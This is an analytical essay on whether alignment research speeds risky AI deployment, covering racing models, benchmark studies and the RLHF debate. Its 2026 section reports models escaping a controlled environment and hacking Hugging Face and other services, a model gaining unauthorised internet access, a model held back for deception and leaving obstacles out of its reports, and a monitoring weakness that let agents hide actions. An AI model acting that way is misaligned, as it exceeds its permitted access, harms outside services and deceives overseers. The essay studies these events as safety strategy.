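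These results depend heavily on counting only existing people. Someone who also cares about possible future generations would accept far less risk for an earlier launch. Bostrom leaves that analysis for future work and doesn't draw policy conclusions. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* still expected people to cite the paper as support for acceleration, and a reply defending the paper conceded that counting only existing people wasn't the right moral view all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

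Bostrom and Gan also give different advice about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, the best pause comes at the beginning. Bostrom expects moderate safety progress until general AI is available, then weeks or months of very rapid progress because researchers can study the real system. He expects progress to stay fast for perhaps another year before slowing. For many settings, he finds it best to reach general AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launch. Sometimes it is even worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

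Part of the reason is that Bostrom expects safety research to improve sharply once the system exists. Gan's paper allows for this to some extent, and tripling research productivity doesn't change the best time to start unless early knowledge also fades. More importantly, Bostrom's AI can cause a catastrophe only when people launch it. He considers a doubling of the ordinary death rate once general AI exists, and finds that it shortens the best pause only modestly. But this adds about 0.2% a month to each person's chance of dying, whereas the hazard of waiting in Gan's scenario is about 5% a month by month 15. A late pause is attractive if a company can study a powerful system without letting it do harm, but very dangerous otherwise.

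## What if deployment depends on how safe a system looks?

In Model 1, someone builds the powerful AI when capability reaches *C*, whatever anyone believes about its safety. Real developers test a system, judge how dangerous it is, and can hold it back. Alignment research may therefore change when they deploy the system as well as how dangerous it is.

### A developer who chooses the date

Suppose a developer deploys a system as soon as the gain exceeds the expected loss from a catastrophe. A catastrophe would cost the developer 100 units. The gain is zero today and rises by one unit a month as the system becomes more capable, so in month *t* the developer accepts a risk of up to *t*%. The actual risk is 60% today, and alignment research lowers it by two percentage points a month. The developer deploys when

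60 − 2*t* = *t*,

which is in month 20, at a risk of 20%.

Suppose a paper lowers the risk by six points without improving capability. If the developer still deployed in month 20, the risk would be 14%. But the risk now becomes acceptable in month 18, when it is 18%, so the developer deploys two months earlier and loses four of the six points of risk reduction.

The size of this offset depends on how the developer sets the limit. If the acceptable risk were always 20%, the paper would bring deployment forward by three months and leave the risk at 20%, so all of its benefit would go into speed. If the developer would deploy in month 20 regardless, as in Model 1, the paper would keep its full six points. (A patient developer would wait longer than the one in the example, because the balance of gain and loss improves every month. The example suits a developer who fears that a rival will deploy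 first.)

The ratio rule still holds after this change. Suppose the paper also makes the system more profitable, which raises the acceptable risk by three points. The developer then deploys in month 17, and the risk is 20%, the same as without the paper. This is because the paper's ratio of six to three equals the world's ratio, which is two points of alignment a month to one of capability. A paper lowers the risk if its ratio is higher than the world's and raises it if its ratio is lower. The developer's response doesn't change which papers lower the risk, but it reduces each paper's effect to a third of what it would be with a fixed capability trigger.

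This holds only if the developer judges the risk correctly and the paper lowers the risk to everyone. Otherwise, alignment research can do harm even if it adds nothing to capability.

### How safety research can hasten a harmful deployment

An online essay describes several ways this could happen, one of which is that safety research can make a dangerous line of products profitable. Nobody can sell a cleaning robot that occasionally kills a baby, so a company that wants to sell cleaning robots has to fix the problem. If the same fix works for stronger systems, the research has no downside. But a stronger system may be dangerous for a new reason, such as having learned to recognise when it is in training. In that case, the earlier research has helped to build a business around systems that it can't make safe.

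Safety research can also make the next system look safer than it is. A company whose products have behaved well will tend to expect the same of their successor. The essay also says that if people do deploy a very powerful AI, there have probably been few major AI disasters beforehand, which could lead those in charge to underestimate the danger even to themselves. It leaves open which way they would err, since people are generally averse to risk but bad at judging small probabilities.

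Even a developer who judges the risk correctly may ignore most of the harm, because it falls on others. Suppose deployment would benefit the developer by 10 units and everyone else by 50, while a catastrophe would harm the developer by 100 and everyone else by 10,000. The developer accepts any risk below 10%, but deployment is good for the world only if the risk is below about 0.6%. A paper that cuts the risk from 12% to 8% therefore leads the developer to deploy when it otherwise wouldn't have, with an expected loss to the world of about 750 units. A later paper that cuts the risk from 8% to 0.5% turns that loss into a small gain. Whether the first paper was worth publishing depends on whether the second arrives before the developer deploys.

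Some safety measures protect only the developer. If better security for its own computers halved what the developer stood to lose, it would accept a risk of 20% instead of 10%. It would then deploy the system with a 12% risk, even though that system was no safer for anyone else.

The essay's author thinks the worst case is that alignment is very hard, decision-makers don't know this, and an almost aligned AI is as dangerous as an unaligned one. In that case, more research has little chance of making the AI safe and a much better chance of getting it deployed. Research on current models looks far better if current methods are nearly good enough.

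Theoretical research could have larger effects, good or bad. Companies have little reason to pay for theory that would help all their rivals, so a theoretical paper is more likely to contribute something that nobody else would have. But that contribution could also be the missing step that makes a nearly general AI profitable.

### A partial solution mistaken for a complete one

A commenter in the 2022 discussion described a case that the ratio test gets wrong. In it, a researcher finds a solution to a large part of alignment that anyone can use and that adds nothing to capability. Several wealthy organisations wrongly conclude that it solves the whole problem. If these organisations can build a powerful AI before someone solves the rest, or before the researcher can convince them otherwise, it may be better to keep the result private.

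The commenter's example was a method for giving an AI exactly the right objective in training, which doesn't address scheming. A developer who doubts that an AI would scheme during training might think that method was enough.

Suppose the paper in the earlier example lowers the risk by three points, but the developer believes it lowers it by six. The developer deploys in month 18, thinking the risk is 18% when it is 21%. Without the paper, the risk at deployment would have been 20%. So the paper does harm even though its *c* is zero and its *a* is positive. With these numbers, at least two-thirds of the apparent improvement has to be real for the paper to help.

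Another participant replied that researchers can publish a method together with its flaws, and that developers will probably build powerful AI with or without a solution. Keeping partial results secret also means one group has to find the complete solution without collaborators or outside critics. The commenter answered that a list of flaws won't help if readers don't believe the remaining problem exists, but agreed that sharing is usually best and suggested telling perhaps five or twenty people first for some results.

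The disagreement is largely about how many developers are waiting for reassurance. If the developer would deploy in month 20 anyway, the same paper lowers the risk by three points instead of raising it by one. Publishing it therefore raises the risk on average only if the chance that the developer is waiting is above 75%. For a paper that seems to be worth six points but is really worth one, the threshold is 25%. The replier thought that many developers, including all the leading companies of the time, would go ahead regardless, which would make nearly any partial solution worth publishing.

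### Racing developers

Competition is the main reason to expect developers to press on. In 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published a simple model of this competition, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each competitor chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, equal to the chance of avoiding disaster if that competitor wins. A competitor's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Each competitor can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to cut theirs.

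Suppose two companies know each other's capability, and one leads by 0.2. If neither values the other's victory, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2 if it wants to be sure of winning, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If each values a safe victory by its rival half as much as its own, the leader can choose 0.4. To beat that, the other company would have to cut its safety below 0.2, and it does at least as well by letting the leader win.

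In this model, the effect of a capability paper depends on who uses it, so a single *c* can't represent the effect of every paper. When rivals see no value in each other's victory, a paper that helps only the trailing company and narrows the gap to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 80% to 90%. One that widens the gap to 0.3 lowers it from 80% to 70%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that players who fear coming second may deploy early, however large the shared catastrophe would be. Suppose a company expects its rival to deploy a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone. If deploying first would carry the same 20% chance, the size of the disaster doesn't affect the company's choice, which depends only on the prize for being first.

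### Firms that would rather slow down

That argument assumes that the rival will go ahead whatever the company does. If each can see and respond to what the other is doing, both may hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

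A firm's own progress raises its profits at a proportional rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. If both firms start at the threshold and race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace themselves by moving with the threshold, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no hazard. Pacing is therefore better for both if λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more profit growth because it loses ground to its rival, so slowing down is worthwhile only if λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α.

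With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms race. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, so what each does depends on what it expects of the other. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing isn't, since a firm at the threshold would gain by slowing down briefly even against a rival that never does. Pacing also requires that safety not start too far behind. If it does, the firms lose too much by waiting for the threshold to catch up, so they race anyway.

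The effect of safety research in this model depends on what it changes. At λ = 0.6, the firms can sustain pacing and face no danger. If research makes systems above the threshold less dangerous and λ falls to 0.4, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. The firms race, and the chance of disaster in the first unit of time is 33%. If research instead makes the threshold advance faster, so that *g* rises to 0.75, the limits fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and even constant racing stops being an equilibrium. Research therefore encourages restraint when it helps companies know how far they can safely go and moves that point forward, but it can remove the reason for restraint when it makes going too far less dangerous.

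This requires firms to see what their rivals are doing, but companies often keep their most advanced models private. When Fudenberg and Koh let a firm hide new capability for a fixed time before deploying it, a longer delay makes cheating more attractive because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing can be sustained only if the delay is short enough.

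Executives have described their position similarly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 discussion in which Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was willing to advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

That paper treats stopping as permanent. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If firms don't trust enough that their rivals are rational, this happens in every equilibrium. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

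### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends Gan's earlier 18-month scenario from one company to three competing companies. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

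A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it removes at least 0.083 of cumulative hazard. Of this, 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize, 0.005 from each company counting only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and 0.0025 from the ordinary preference for earlier profits. Under a common rule that maximises the companies' joint value, only the 0.0025 remains, so they accept far more delay.

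| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

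The 18 months is an input, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability. The 69 months follows from the model, but it leaves out customers, who would wait years longer for better systems, and any harm to people outside the companies. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%, so the gap is 21 points instead of 69.

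Restraint by one company achieves much less. If one company adopts the common rule's 0.06% and the other two respond as they like, those two cut their research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement if the rule bound all three.

The model also estimates the offset in the first example. If safety research were 25% more productive and the companies didn't change speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by raising capability research to 61% of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 66%. In the cases where safety research is more productive, the companies' response cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Safety knowledge here lowers the hazard at every level of capability rather than moving a threshold, so companies have less to gain from waiting.

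These results also challenge the usual case for secrecy. Gan finds that if every company published all its capability findings immediately, they would slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. In the ratio model, by contrast, publishing a capability result only does harm. But real companies publish late and keep some results back, and Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals who could use what they publish, so the finding only weakly supports publishing any particular result.

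Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The voluntary accord commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord can make each system safer without weakening the reason to race. If every company devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would still be 54% if they raced, compared with 4% if they followed a common rule.

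### The trigger in 2026

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are a rough test of whether capability alone triggers deployment. In late September the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model hadn't met safety standards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

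A fixed capability trigger doesn't fit this decision. But the delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later. The faults would also have annoyed customers, so the decision doesn't show how much profit the company would give up to avoid a danger that customers couldn't see.

The released model wasn't clearly better aligned than the one already on sale. Most of its alignment scores were similar, and according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found it more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1, although the new model may still have improved on GPT-6.1. It was also the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A developer who requires each model to score about as well as the last can keep deploying stronger systems even as the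 alignment those systems need increases.

OpenAI also made training depend on apparent safety. In August it announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" (quoted in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

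This gives some alignment research a hidden *c*. A better test of whether a model is aligned doesn't make the model more capable, but if it lets the company start its largest training run a week earlier, it brings forward a week of that company's progress. That is worth accepting if the test is reliable, since the test may also stop a run that should not go ahead. If the test mostly gives false reassurance, it speeds up the company's progress without protecting against such a run.

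The first pause came after models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the Hugging Face breach to an unreleased model. In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The company resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents.

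These incidents did far less damage than the catastrophe in the ratio model, but they happened before any decision to release the AI systems. A developer can therefore cause harm while still deciding whether a system is safe enough to deploy. Holding back a release removes only the danger from customers' use, and the company may keep training the system and using it internally.

An incident can also make developers more careful. If one raised the perceived risk in the first example by six percentage points without changing the real risk, the developer would deploy in month 22 instead of month 20, and the delay would reduce the real risk at deployment from 20% to 16%. Safety work that prevents small incidents but not large ones could remove this warning. This is a good reason to report incidents and investigate near misses, but not to allow incidents, since they harm people and may not lead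 to caution.

A system may also appear to have had no incidents because nobody noticed them. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

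If a system can do irreversible harm during testing, the decision that matters is whether to train it, or whether to give it tools and access to other computers. Developers have to decide whether to train it before it exists, so their only evidence about how safe it will be comes from weaker models.

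## Can anyone measure the ratio?

To apply the ratio rule, a researcher needs to know the ratio *a*/*c* of the proposed work and the ratio *R* of the research it displaces. People have tried to measure these ratios, and have made more progress measuring capability than alignment.

### Capability externalities

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed using experiments to judge safety research. They use the term "capabilities externality" for capability progress that safety research causes as a side effect. They advise researchers to test how much a new method improves a safety metric and how much it changes a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for image models to classify.

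Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of detecting unfamiliar inputs, such as a teapot shown to a network trained only on cats and dogs. Ordinary image models get better at this as they become more accurate, so anyone can improve the safety metric just by building a better classifier. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to improve detection by more than this trend predicts. There is room to do so, since a series of forum posts from the same year extends the trend line and finds that a perfectly accurate classifier would score only about 88% at detection, where guessing scores 50%.

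In the ratio model, a method can beat the trend and still leave detection lower at the trigger. Suppose each extra point of accuracy brings half a point of detection, and safety researchers deliberately add another 0.2 points in the time the world takes to gain one point of accuracy. A method that raises accuracy by two points and detection by 1.2 is 0.2 points above the trend. But it also takes away the time in which other researchers would have added 0.4 points, so detection ends up 0.2 points lower at the trigger. (The half-point that comes with each point of accuracy cancels out, because the world gets it whoever supplies the accuracy.) A method that leaves accuracy unchanged takes away none of that time, and Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that the most cautious researchers aim for this.

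An alignment researcher objected to that stricter standard in an online exchange, arguing that ten units of safety with one of capability are better than one unit of safety with none, if the units take similar amounts of work. The researcher preferred to subtract some multiple of the time lost from the safety progress, which is *a* − *Rc*. A defender of the standard agreed that the balance of safety and capability is what ultimately matters, but thought that competition and wishful thinking would distort people's estimates of it. Avoiding side effects is also easier to check, because it requires no exchange rate between safety and capability.

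The two also disagreed about what "capability" means. The defender meant general abilities such as reasoning and planning. The objector pointed out that unreliable models and confident falsehoods keep companies from selling AI for many purposes, so research that fixes these problems makes AI more valuable even if accuracy scores don't change. If the extra revenue funds capability research, it adds to *c*, but an accuracy test wouldn't measure that.

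Tests on a single model also miss a paper's effect on later research. *SEDATE* (2026), for instance, tests a safety method that acts on a chosen set of a model's neurons. It compares seven models with and without the method on five capability benchmarks, including reading comprehension and school mathematics, to check that the method doesn't make them less useful. Because the model stays the same, each comparison isolates the method's direct effect. But *c* also includes whatever other researchers build after reading the paper, and no experiment on the original models can detect that.

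### The Safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, asked in *Safetywashing* (2024) whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from capability. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put the benchmarks on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability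 benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Quality of conversation, as a proxy for human preferences | 0.79 |
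| Bias (three benchmarks) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, or prompts designed to get around safeguards (three benchmarks) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (three benchmarks) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A benchmark's name was a poor guide to whether it did, as two measures of calibration show. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score, which people also use to assess calibration, had a correlation of 0.96.

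The Brier score penalizes inaccuracy as well as poor calibration, and lower scores are better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time but assigns 100% confidence to every answer. It is overconfident but scores 0.10. A company could therefore report a large improvement in "calibration" after making its model more accurate but worse calibrated.

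Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should focus on problems that will remain as models grow. In the ratio model, a paper on a problem that larger models would solve anyway has a small *a*, because others would have got the same result without it. Sycophancy is a better target by this standard, since the more capable models in the study were more sycophantic.

### Correlation and effect

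These correlations don't measure the *a* or *c* of any paper. Suppose researchers invent a method that adds ten points to every model's score on a safety benchmark. The models stay in the same order and the correlation with capability doesn't change, although the method may have a large *a*. A high correlation doesn't mean that a paper has a large *c* either. For example, the Brier score is a bad way to compare different models, but if a researcher recalibrates one model without changing its answers, any improvement in its score is due to calibration.

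The more capable models in such a study also tend to differ from the others in age, size, developer and safety training, any of which could produce the correlation. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a measure of misalignment among 21 models. The correlation was 0.07 among 19 models added later and −0.16 among all 40, though the uncertainty range for all 40 included the original value. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation was positive in some organisations and negative in others, and averaged close to zero. Models with similar capability scores had different safety scores depending on who made them, which suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal.

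The same study found a positive correlation of 0.34 for jailbreak resistance among 41 models, whereas Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations. The tests and models differ, so this doesn't prove that the relationship changed, but treating the 2024 figures as constants would be unwise.

Even the division into safety and capability benchmarks isn't fixed. Ren and colleagues treated Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, as an alignment benchmark, and found a correlation of 0.62 with capability. A year later, *PropensityBench* (2025) used the same leaderboard, by then called LMArena, as its measure of capability. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 with safety, measured by how inclined models were towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity. A paper that raised a model's rating on this leaderboard would have added to *a* in the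 first study and to *c* in the second.

### The dispute over human feedback

People have tried to estimate *c* for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) after the event. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI, arguing that researchers need to put basic solutions into practice before they can make much progress on harder problems. More ambitious methods, such as debate between AI systems, also use many of the same components as RLHF.

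He thought the downside was small because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as human feedback, which companies would have adopted anyway once they needed it. Safety researchers are also a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period, and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

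One critic estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback. Christiano at first found the $10 billion unreasonable. But the critic was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. He estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because more of this money would go directly towards general AI and Google and Microsoft might now race each other.

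Half of the critic's figure is four to eight weeks, roughly ten times Christiano's few days. Under the ratio rule, the critic should require about ten times as much alignment progress from the work as Christiano does. Neither quantified how much progress the work had produced.

Some evidence on *c* came from two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning from human preferences. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Others replied that the two might also differ in their original training data. It isn't clear that text-davinci-002 shows what models would be like without the research, since it too relied on human ratings. The critic later pointed to the aggressive behaviour of Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, as a sign that a product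 without this kind of reinforcement learning wasn't commercially viable. This argument depended on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano answered that most research mainly gets things done sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. If others would soon have done the same work, both *a* and *c* shrink, so being replaceable improves the ratio only if the alignment benefits start earlier than the capability benefits.

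Christiano thought they did, because alignment researchers could start on the next steps before the method had much commercial value. But a participant who had expected those next steps to work on fairly small models admitted to underestimating the size needed by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the follow-up research hadn't worked well on GPT-3, so researchers could perhaps have waited for someone else to develop the method and spent the time on other work.

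Conjecture, the alignment company with the infohazard policy, also replied. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that few people were working at the frontier before ChatGPT, so an idea that seems obvious might have gone unused for some time. It also warns that capability grows exponentially at first, so a small push early on can bring catastrophe significantly closer.

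The second point is partly right. Suppose capability is at 10 and doubles every year. A paper that adds one unit brings every later level forward by about 50 days. Adding the same unit when capability is at 1,000 brings later levels forward by only half a day. More time is therefore lost when the unit is added early, but the loss stays at 50 days however long the exponential growth continues. The loss would be larger only if the paper had some further effect, such as leading new companies to join a race.

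Conjecture adds that if every alignment researcher dismissed a small acceleration, the total could be large. This is true of *c*, but the benefits add up too, so a large total doesn't show whether the ratio is good enough. A better reason for caution is that the estimates are likely to be biased. Capability research brings much more money and prestige than alignment research, so people have a strong incentive to find arguments that their capability work is harmless. For this reason, Conjecture wants the case for such work to be overwhelming, not just plausible.

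### Interpretability and scaling

People disagree in a similar way about interpretability research, with much less evidence. The defender of avoiding side effects couldn't name a leading model whose accuracy interpretability research had improved, and considered the field reliably beneficial. Others expected a better understanding of networks to help people design them, and one cited a 2022 paper on a new language-model design as a possible early example. Nobody estimated how much time interpretability research had saved capability researchers.

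The estimate of *c* can also depend on where one piece of research ends and the next begins. Dario Amodei, who later led Anthropic, has confirmed a colleague's recollection that the safety team he started at OpenAI did early work on scaling, the study of how models improve as they grow. The team thought forecasting AI progress would help people take safety seriously. According to a secondhand account from an OpenAI employee, the company also scaled up language models partly to have something to apply human feedback to. If we count the larger models as part of the human feedback programme, its *c* is far greater than if we count only the training method. Its *a* is also greater, because researchers needed capable models to test many of their ideas.

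### Safety's share of AI research

The other unknown is *R*. Nobody measures it directly, so people usually start from safety's share of the inputs to AI research. The figures mentioned so far differ by a factor of about 40.

| Figure | What it counts | Ratio of safety to other work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 safety researcher to 300 capability researchers | People in the whole field, from an old headcount | 0.003 |
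| 7 people in a company of about 400 | One alignment team at OpenAI, from the same source | 0.018 |
| 5% of resources | One writer's picture of a typical AI company | 0.053 |
| 6% of research computing power | Anthropic, in one week of July 2026 | 0.064 |
| 12% of computing power for AI-driven research | The same company and week | 0.136 |

Anthropic may do more safety research than most companies, which would explain part of the difference. But the figures also measure different things. A theorist adds one to a headcount but uses almost no computing power, while a single large experiment can use more computing power than a team of theorists. The OpenAI figure leaves out safety work by other teams and counts employees who may do no research.

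All of these figures depend on what people call safety research. Ren and colleagues point out that people tend to label work as safety research because a safety team did it, and that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety research in grant applications. If half of Anthropic's safety computing power in that week really advanced capability, the ratio would be 3 to 97, or 0.031, instead of 0.064.

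The opposite error could be larger. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that methods developed to make models more accurate, such as pretraining on large amounts of data, also made them more robust. Suppose there are 300 capability researchers for every safety researcher, and each produces 1% as much alignment as the safety researcher does. Together they produce three times as much as the safety researcher, so *R* is four times what the headcount suggests.

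Safety researchers also add to capability, though perhaps not much. The alignment researcher who objected to avoiding all side effects guessed that if 10% of researchers worked on safety and ignored their effect on capability, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The same number of extra capability researchers would speed it up by only about 3%, because so many people already do capability work and computing power limits what they can achieve. So if a company doubled its capability staff, its ratio of safety to capability researchers would halve, but *R* might fall by much less.

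A share of inputs would be a good estimate of *R* if we also measured papers in inputs. We could define *a* as the researcher-years of safety work that a paper replaces, and *c* as the researcher-years of capability work it replaces. We could then use the headcount ratio to estimate how much safety work the world loses when the trigger comes earlier. This assumes that one researcher's year is worth about the same as another's, and that the ratio will still hold just before the trigger.

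Even then, the same paper can be clearly worth publishing on one figure and clearly harmful on another. Suppose a paper replaces one year of a safety researcher's work and 40 years of capability researchers' work. By the headcount for the whole field, the world would have produced only 0.13 years of safety work alongside those 40 years, so the paper leaves it 0.87 years of safety work ahead. If Anthropic's 0.064 is the right figure, the world would have produced 2.6 years of safety work, so the paper leaves it 1.6 years behind.

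### The missing unit

Better data on staff and computing power would narrow this range, but we still wouldn't know how much alignment progress those inputs produce. Capability can be measured roughly, because models that do well on one capability test usually do well on others. This allowed Ren and colleagues to reduce 12 benchmarks to one score.

Alignment tests often agree with one another less than capability tests do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) studied 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same kind of capability ranked models consistently, but tests of the same kind of safety didn't. For bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, the correlations between tests of the same kind were often close to zero or negative. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the Safetywashing data to compare benchmarks that don't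 track capability, and found that many were barely related to one another, except for the three on jailbreaks.

The tests may still be good, because safety may consist of several separate properties. But then someone has to decide how much each property counts toward a single total. If one method makes a model better at resisting jailbreaks and another makes it less sycophantic, which method ranks higher depends on those weights. Where safety requires every property at once, as with the bottlenecks in inspecting and supervising AI systems, no fixed set of weights works.

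Definitions of safety are also still changing. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful requests, but that recent work also considers whether a safe answer is helpful, for example by explaining the refusal. A model that refuses without explanation could get a perfect score under the old definition and a lower one under the new, so scores from different years may not be comparable.

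Alignment has a natural unit in principle, the "nines of reliability" that Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow from engineering. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Each additional nine divides the chance of failure by ten. This is the earlier logarithmic measure of alignment on a different scale, with one nine equal to about 2.3 units of safety knowledge in Gan's model.

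Current tests can confirm only the first few nines of reliability. Ren and colleagues' jailbreak requests cover 410 kinds of harmful behaviour. If a model passed one test of each, and these were a random sample of the situations it will face, we could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was below about 0.7%, or roughly two nines. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, 11 of the 22 models with jailbreak scores refused every request in one test, so that test couldn't show which of them was safer or whether further research had improved them. Escape from human control, the failure that matters most in the ratio model, is even harder to test for, because nobody can let an AI escape repeatedly to see how often it happens.

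No one has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard in Gan's model either, and his results depend heavily on it. When Gan halves the productivity of safety research and keeps the hazards before any research the same, a ceiling on the monthly hazard lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. When he instead adjusts those hazards so that development at full speed again has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the same ceiling raises the chance.
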